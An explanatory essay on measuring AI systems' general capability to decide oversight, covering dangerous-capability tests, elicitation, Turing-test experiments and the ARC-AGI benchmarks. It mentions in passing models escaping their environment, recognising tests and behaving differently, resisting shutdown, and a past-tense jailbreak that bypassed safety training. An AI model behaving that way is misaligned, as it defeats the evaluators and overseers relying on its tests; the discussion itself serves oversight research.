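# Measuring the general capability of AI systems to decide how closely to oversee them

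## Why oversight depends on measured capability

The general capability of an AI system is how well it performs across many kinds of cognitive task. A chess engine that beats every human player has very little general capability because it can only play chess. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has much more, since it can draft a contract, debug software and answer chemistry questions. Companies that build these models, government institutes and independent evaluators all try to measure general capability. Their methods include conversations, puzzles, long software tasks and statistical indices that combine many tests into one number. They measure it partly to follow progress and partly to decide how much oversight each system needs. Oversight here means the testing, monitoring, security, access limits and human review that people apply to a system.

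### Capability and harm

The case for tying oversight to capability starts from the premise that a more capable system can do more harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that large-scale harm is hard to cause, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause it often fail. A model that excels at a wider range of tasks offers more ways to cause such harm, and may supply the skill that a malicious user lacks.

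Besides misuse of that kind, a system can cause harm through misaligned action, in which it pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended, or through plain error. Error is less directly linked to capability, because a more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes on any given task, but people also give it more consequential work. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, expects more capable and more general systems to be used in more safety-critical settings, where they will more often encounter situations unlike any in their training. AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, also leave people less time to step in before a failure does damage.

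The case for oversight doesn't depend on whether a system is intelligent in some deeper sense. The chapter *Intelligence*, in a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that a system able to plan, manipulate or deceive poses the same risk whether it does so through real understanding or sophisticated pattern matching. The chapter describes general capability by how well a system performs and across how large a share of cognitive tasks. It suggests that excellent performance on a narrow range of tasks may call for different precautions from middling performance on a broad range.

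A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a single skill that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Shevlane and colleagues list nine such capabilities, including deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to escape its local environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. These tests are more informative than a general score for deciding on safeguards, but dangerous capabilities are hard to separate from general ones. Burden objects that writing malware is programming ability applied to a bad end, and hardly a capability in itself, since the same ability serves to defend a network. Shevlane and colleagues expect results on dangerous capabilities to correlate often with a model's overall capability. They also concede that nobody can list every route to extreme harm in advance, and evaluators can hardly test for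 a danger they have not thought of. A general measure may therefore give evaluators reason to examine a model more closely, though it cannot identify which dangers to test for.

### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do, as distinct from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Burden observes that most people have the skills to do serious damage, but social norms and incentives keep them from using those skills that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI might fail, makes a similar point about machines. Proof that a system can complete a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. Burden concludes that evaluators are mistaken to search for dangerous capabilities and should look instead for the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

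Capability remains a basis for safeguards, although the objection is a good one. When someone misuses a system, the user supplies the bad intention and the system only has to comply. Propensity does matter for misalignment, but it is very hard to establish. A model's statement in a test that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Developers should deploy such a model only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about its behaviour. Under this rule, capability determines how severe the harm could be, and evidence about propensity can justify relaxing the precautions only as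 far as that evidence is trustworthy.

### From a score to a safeguard

Getting from a test to a safeguard takes several inferences. An evaluator tests the system and infers its ability from the score. Somebody then judges the risk, based on that ability and on who will use the system and for what, and safeguards are chosen based on that judgement. Each step can fail, and doing one step well does not make up for a failure at another.

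The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. One long-established benchmark consists of film reviews from the website IMDB, which the system must label as favourable or unfavourable. Burden questions what a high score on it would prove. A program might score quite well with no ability to detect sentiment in writing if it picked out the film's name, looked up its average rating online and answered "favourable" whenever the rating was high. If such a shortcut works, the benchmark has poor construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure.

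Even a test without shortcuts yields a score that needs interpreting. The score is usually an average over the test items, so it depends on the mix of easy and hard ones. A system that solves every small maze and no large one scores 90 per cent on a test where nine in ten mazes are small and 10 per cent on a test where one in ten is small, though its ability is the same. Burden would prefer evaluators to report the largest maze that the system can reliably solve, because that figure does not depend on the mix and allows a prediction about the next maze. This is harder to do, because it requires a theory of what makes an item difficult. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, finds that such theories are mostly absent and that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the benchmark.

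Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them. If two systems both answer 99 per cent of the questions correctly, the test cannot show whether one would do far better on harder questions. A system may also score high because it memorized the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, warns that many models may have trained on questions that evaluators later used to test them, and that most developers neither track nor disclose this.

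Even if an evaluator infers a model's ability correctly, the risk still depends on the setting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. They cite an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as what other tools appear later and how well society can absorb an attack.

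A developer with a worrying result can then choose among safeguards, such as delaying or pausing training, releasing the model to a few users first, cutting off its network access, or monitoring its use more intensively. Many developers commit in advance to capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or judged capability at which particular safeguards become mandatory. Some laws also contain thresholds. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision on this before release. The safeguard may also not work. For example, researchers have got past models' safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A developer may also have tested a safeguard only in the laboratory, without the permissions and components that the deployed system has.

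### What a pass and a failure show

If a model tries to break into a practice computer network and fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have gotten the best out of it. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, and its history is discouraging for anyone who wants to certify that a model cannot do something. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was many months old before researchers discovered that prompting it to write out intermediate steps of reasoning significantly improved its performance. Anyone who had tested it on hard problems before then would have underestimated it.

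Much of elicitation depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. One harness may let the model run code, read the error messages and try again, while another gives it a question and a single chance to answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on tasks that require a series of actions. On some of these tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between versions of the model did. A capability claim that omits the elicitation is therefore, in the paper's phrase, "really just a claim about a testing configuration". In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to specify how they accessed the model, which settings and auxiliary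 tools they used, and what limits applied to queries or output length.

A failed test shows that a system can't do a task only if the evaluators elicited its full ability. They can't be quite sure they did, because someone may later find a better prompt or harness. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes a failure even harder to interpret. A pass is stronger evidence, because it shows that the system can do the tasks unless the answers had leaked into its training data.

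A pass shows only that the system can do the tasks tested. A system that breaks into an undefended practice network may not be able to break into a bank's network, and the film-review program could not handle a novel. One success also does not show that a system is reliable. A system that succeeds once in twenty attempts is of little use to an employer, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can try twenty times and needs to get in only once.

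Oversight is harder because a model's failures are weaker evidence about its capability than its successes. A developer who wants to release a model with light safeguards has to argue that it cannot do certain things, and must rely on failures to show this.

### Two ways to be wrong

If evaluators underestimate a system's capability, it reaches the public, or the developer's own staff, with weaker security and monitoring than it needs. Shevlane and colleagues call one cause of this "overtrust in evaluations", a false sense of security from reassuring results. Overestimating capability wastes effort on unnecessary safeguards and delays useful systems. The delay also harms people if the system would have helped doctors or researchers.

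Capability tests err in both directions, so people cannot simply correct for a consistent bias. Poor elicitation makes systems look weaker than they are, while leaked questions and tidy laboratory conditions make them look stronger. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent wrote functional code that still needed considerable human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Such a test result can overstate a system's usefulness but still give a fair picture of its danger, because an attacker does not need good documentation.

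Policymakers weighing these two errors face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed. Waiting too long is harder to undo, because a developer can lift an unnecessary safeguard once better evidence arrives, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) have been published online. In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

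Such caution has limits. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. And always assuming the worst would mean overseeing every system equally closely, whatever the tests found, so there would be little point in running them.

### Why measurement has to be repeated

Any measurement of a leading system goes out of date quickly. Developers now release new models every few weeks, and Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation takes years. Developers can get some warning of a new model's abilities by testing smaller or earlier models and extrapolating, but this can miss abilities that emerge only at larger scale.

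Existing models change as well. Their developers train them further, sometimes on data from their own users, and connect them to new tools. Many recent models also do better on hard problems when they have more computing power to work through intermediate steps, so a model may become more capable without any change to its weights if its operator uses more computing power for each answer. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test models at regular intervals during training, before release, and before any update that could increase the risk. They also recommend that developers monitor how people use the system and design new tests based on what they find.

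Governments have the same need and usually less information. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure the capabilities and impacts of AI systems over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposed a stronger measure, a legal duty on developers to report what their systems can do. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so a government that received every report on time might still not learn what it needed to know.

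## The Turing test

The oldest proposal for measuring a machine's general capability is to hold a conversation with it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", a Gallup poll could settle it. He thought this was absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

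### The imitation game

Turing's game begins with a judge who questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, by typed messages. The judge must say which is the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will be wrong as often as before. He also guessed that by about 2000 a judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction is separate from the game, though writers often quote its figures as the pass mark.

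In the version researchers now treat as standard, a judge chats by text with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine. Both try to convince the judge that they are the human, and when time runs out the judge decides which one is. The machine passes if, over many games, judges pick the human no more often than they would by guessing.

A simpler version has only one witness, and the judge decides whether it is human. This is easier for the machine, because the judge can compare it only with a general idea of how people talk. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game of this kind with more than 1.5 million players. After chatting for two minutes, players identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when the partner was a machine. In three-party tests of older language models, judges correctly identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

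The test is arguably general because the judge may raise almost any subject and follow up on answers that seem weak. It also has no fixed list of questions for a developer to train on, which is an advantage over most benchmarks.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The first systems to pass a controlled three-party test did so in experiments by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) reports two experiments, first released as a preprint in 2025, and a longer replication. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before each one.

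The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, in the second experiment, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness. The judge talked to the human witness and the machine on a split screen that looked like a messaging app, and sent the first message to each. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to their length. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained the choice. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and the median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

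Three of the machine witnesses were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and the older GPT-4o. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules, many of which turn the user's statement into a question. Jones and Bergen included it as a baseline that attentive judges should recognize as a machine.

All three language models played with a minimal prompt, which told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included the game's instructions and some recent news. In other games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played with a persona prompt, which added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

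| System | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of games and probed opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. Of the reasons they gave for their verdicts, 27 per cent concerned linguistic style, such as a typo, and 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation. Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

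Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, but they rarely did either. A language model in this test has to hide much of what it knows, and verdicts were also more accurate than most when judges picked a witness as human for not knowing something.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment in which every game lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt. The 205 participants, all from Prolific, played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

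### Reading the win rates

A win rate of 56 per cent should be compared with a benchmark of 50 per cent. If judges can't tell the two witnesses apart, they can only guess, so a machine that imitated a person perfectly would win about half its games. The exact share would vary by chance. Over the 247 games LLaMa played with the persona prompt, guessing would produce a win rate between about 44 and 56 per cent in 95 runs of the experiment out of 100. A machine fails only if its win rate is too far below 50 per cent for chance to explain.

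LLaMa's 56 per cent is an average of two different results, both of which count as passes. Undergraduates chose it over the real person 45 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, while Prolific participants chose it significantly more often than chance.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of 254 games. That is about seven standard deviations above 50 per cent, so they were clearly not guessing. They could detect some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but they took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test compares a witness with the judge's idea of a human, which a machine may fit better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

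Under this rule, a machine can pass because there is too little evidence against it. Careless judges who chose at random would pass any machine. ELIZA serves as a check on this, and judges in both groups rejected it significantly more often than chance, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak imitation. A small sample can also let a machine pass, and including ELIZA does not fix that. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42 per cent) on Prolific, which was not significantly below 50 per cent, so it technically passed. At the same rate over ten times as many games, it would clearly have failed.

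### The effect of a prompt

GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the minimal prompt and 73 per cent with the persona, although only the instructions differed. A developer who had tried only the minimal prompt on the undergraduates would have reported that the model could not pass. GPT-4o's score of 21 per cent may also understate its ability, because it was never given the persona. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and other colleagues, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77 per cent of the time.

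Jones and Bergen had also picked the winning combination in advance, from an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts. They deny that this undermines the pass, since every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. That is a fair reply if the question is what the system can be made to do, but it leaves open how much of the success is due to the model and how much to the person who wrote the prompt. Bergen said in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego news release about the study, that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

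A newer model seems to have closed part of that gap. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model. They described the experiment to the model and used the prompt it suggested at their request. The prompt called for short answers, incomplete sentences and small inconsistencies, and warned against lists and constant friendly validation. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

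They had predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish is less common in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to show that judges could not tell the model from a human, since the results would also fit judges who were right about twice as often as they were wrong. There was also no weak baseline like ELIZA for comparison. The judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, but only 2 of those verdicts were correct and 15 were wrong. The model had usually written the colloquial answer.

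### Objections to the test

The philosopher Ned Block argued against the test in 1981 by imagining a machine that could pass it without being intelligent. A conversation of limited length can take only finitely many sensible courses, so programmers could in principle write them all down. The machine would search this list for an entry that matches the conversation so far and type the next line. All the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Block concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends on how the system produces that behaviour.

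The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, a conversation with eleven turns would need a list with 10³³ branches, and eleven turns is about what each side managed in the 15-minute games. Block accepted that the machine was impractical, but he was arguing against the claim that intelligence consists in passing the test, and a counterexample to that claim only has to be possible. His objection has much less force against the more modest claim that passing is evidence of ability, because any machine that people can actually build must compress or generalise in some way.

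A weaker version of Block's worry applies to language models. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective at telling models from people. They suggest that models can easily imitate writing about love or the wind on one's face because the training data contain so much of it. A judge who asks about such familiar subjects is testing recall more than thought. Segersven and Henttonen reply that calling this mere mimicry underrates how much competence fluent conversation takes. In an earlier test by Segersven and a colleague, a model could reproduce the slang and facts of rock climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or training discipline.

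Robert French, a cognitive scientist, objected in 1990 that the test detects human experience, so an intelligent machine without that experience would fail. He imagined questions that draw on associations people pick up by living in a human body and culture, such as asking how well "Flugblogs" would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. He compared the Turing test to a test for flight that an aeroplane would fail because it was devised by islanders who had only ever seen seagulls fly.

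French expected such questions to expose machines more or less indefinitely. The experiments count against that forecast, since models without a body or a childhood won at least half their games, apparently because text contains so many traces of human associations. But the experiments support his view of what the test measures. Judges attended to tone and personality, ignorance was a good sign of a human, and Jones and Bergen themselves suggest reading the test as one of humanlikeness. If so, a machine can fail for reasons unrelated to its capability, such as knowing too much, writing too well or admitting to being an AI.

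Other critics complain that the test rewards deception, because the machine has to lie throughout while the human witness can be honest. Some readers think Turing meant both the man and the machine to pretend to be a woman, which would make his original game fairer in this respect. Jones called the test "a game about lying" in the university's release, and he thinks the results imply that models are very good at lying.

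This is a sound criticism of the Turing test as a test of intelligence. Overseers still have reason to measure whether a system can convince people it is human, because such a system could be used for fraud or to spread misinformation. However, the lie is narrow and the prompt asks for it, so the win rate shows that a model can sustain a false identity when instructed, but is not evidence that it would deceive anyone without being told to.

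### Harder versions

Many of these faults come from easy conditions, such as short chats, untrained judges and witnesses who are strangers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on much stricter conditions for a $20,000 bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil says that one will. Their rules, published in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), call for three judges, three human witnesses and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four by text for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours per trial.

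To pass, the computer must then be declared human by at least two of the three judges. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. The ranking is useful when a judge calls everyone human, because that judge must still put the candidates in order. The rules also let the human witnesses invent their life stories, which reduces the machine's disadvantage in having to lie. A committee with a representative of each side chooses the judges, so neither man can fill the panel with gullible or hostile people.

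Two hours of questioning would give a judge time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, and to raise topics that a short persona prompt does not cover. Existing experiments allow much less questioning. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but participants judged and answered at the same time, and judges asked only about five questions on average. But the bet has a statistical weakness. If the three judges guessed at random, a majority would declare the computer human half the time. Requiring at least three trials per session helps, but the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

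In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, was widely reported to have passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim, even though it was in his favour. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

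Expert judges would address a different fault, laypeople's tendency to look for the wrong signs. It isn't obvious who counts as an expert, because neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy in Jones and Bergen's experiments. Judges' methods mattered more than their self-reported knowledge. Jailbreaks and nonsense worked well in the American games, and in the Finnish ones judges who probed known limits of language models were right more often than wrong, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. If trained judges could catch a model that laypeople cannot, the original pass would partly reflect the judges' inexperience.

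Wellyanto and colleagues make the game harder by using people who know one another. The judge must tell a particular friend or colleague from an impersonator, so sounding human is not enough. They built a system to impersonate one of the researchers, using a language model and ten years of that researcher's messages. Judges chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over a friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive.

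### What a pass tells an overseer

Passing the standard test shows that a system can impersonate an ordinary stranger in a text conversation of five to fifteen minutes. Using the persona prompt required no special access to the model, so an overseer should assume that users can get the same performance from any model that accepts such instructions. Bergen's examples of people who would want this ability include those who use bots to get others to share social security numbers or vote for a party. This is a good reason to monitor for fraud and require automated accounts to identify themselves, but a poor reason to tighten security around a model's weights.

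The finding doesn't carry over to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary test of systems that converse aloud, human judges correctly classified about 84 per cent of the dialogues between a person and a machine. Across all the dialogues, nine AI models averaged 45 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for people, so a platform could not simply have used one of them for detection.

The Turing test doesn't measure most of what an overseer needs to know. A judge who asks a witness about their weekend learns nothing about whether the witness could break into a network, help with a dangerous experiment or work on software for a day without supervision. The test also doesn't examine learning in unfamiliar settings, which the ARC-AGI puzzles target, or measure abilities separately, as human test batteries do.

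An overseer also cannot use the win rate to rank systems or track progress. Once a machine matches people's expectations of a human, there is no reason to expect further capability to raise its score, and showing too much knowledge may make it lose games. Even below that level, the ranking is unreliable. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

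## The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns to solve problems unlike those it has practised on. They grew out of the AI researcher François Chollet's argument, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. We can therefore infer little from a chess engine's strength about how it would handle a game it had never seen.

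Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two systems start with the same relevant knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. His formal definition also accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn and how much those tasks differ from its earlier experience.

A test of intelligence in this sense needs tasks that nobody can prepare for. If a system has practised on similar tasks, its score partly reflects the practice, and an examiner rarely knows how much it has practised. To avoid this, Chollet made every task new and relied only on knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside.

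*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. An overseer doesn't have to settle that question, because it is useful either way to know how readily a system picks up skills it wasn't tested on.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few examples of an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

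Suppose the first input is a square outline of green cells on a black background, and in the output the inside of the square has turned yellow. The rule might be to fill every green shape, or only squares. The second pair has two green outlines, one with a gap in its side, and only the closed one turns yellow inside. The third pair has an irregular closed outline, which also turns yellow inside. The rule that fits all three is to fill any area the green cells completely enclose. The solver then gets a larger grid with several outlines, some of them broken, and has to produce the whole output.

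People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, also uses grids, but solvers must combine several rules or work out what a symbol stands for. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds.

### Games without instructions

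ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

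The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so scores on hidden and public games are not comparable.

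Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means only that at least two testers solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public set.

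### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on whether it wins. For each level, let *a* be the number of actions the AI system took and *h* the human baseline, which is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. The level score is

S = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and a level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error nearly worthless. ARC Prize also stops a run once it has used five times the human number of actions, at which point the level would be worth only 4 per cent. (The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but the paper's text gives 115 per cent as the maximum,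 as does *VISTA* (2026), a study that uses the metric.)

The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so doing well on early levels doesn't make up for failing later ones. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 per cent. The final result is the average over all the games.

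Only actions that affect the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. This is a narrow reading of Chollet's idea of efficiency, because it measures how much experience of a game the system needed but not how much computing power it used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

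### How fast the scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for AI systems longer than its successors did. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the benchmark's hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5 per cent. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly unsolved to nearly saturated in 14 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

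The table gives scores that ARC Prize verified on hidden tasks. ARC Prize says it runs these tests itself because companies often use different tasks and prompts for the scores they report.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best models | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
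| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

The Opus 5 results come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (24 July 2026), which also reports a score of 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, called Astra's score a record.

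The earliest ARC-AGI-3 scores are slightly uncertain. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with the second-best of ten players as the human baseline. ARC Prize's revised April paper used the easier median baseline and put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize later changed its instructions to every model, explicitly inviting them to carry notes forward. It did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. These changes are too small to explain a rise from below 1 per cent to above 60.

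### Preparing for the unpreparable

High scores on the first two versions may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and then train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the ARC puzzles do. This shows that the model's training data included ARC data, but not how much of its score depended on it.

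ARC-AGI-3 gives developers less to train on, but its format has been public since March 2026 and anyone can build similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that targeted training may have contributed to Opus 5's lead, and cites Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar kind of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of that type. Witness is only one small benchmark, and its results can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize attributes the lead to stronger logical reasoning.

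The low scores are also open to doubt. *DiG-bench* (2026), a study of how models discover the rules of games, rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version scored 0.40 per cent in the foundation's April figures, cleared every level of all five. Some of the original difficulty may therefore have come from reading a large grid and reasoning about space. But the text versions could not reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly, so they may simply have been easier.

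### One model, two scores

The largest dispute about ARC-AGI-3 concerns the harness that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize at first used one minimal harness for every company's models. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI objected that this harness had severely limited GPT-5.6 Sol in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of that record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

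OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material when the conversation grew too long. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark were unacceptable but general settings available to every customer were fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but accepted this as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

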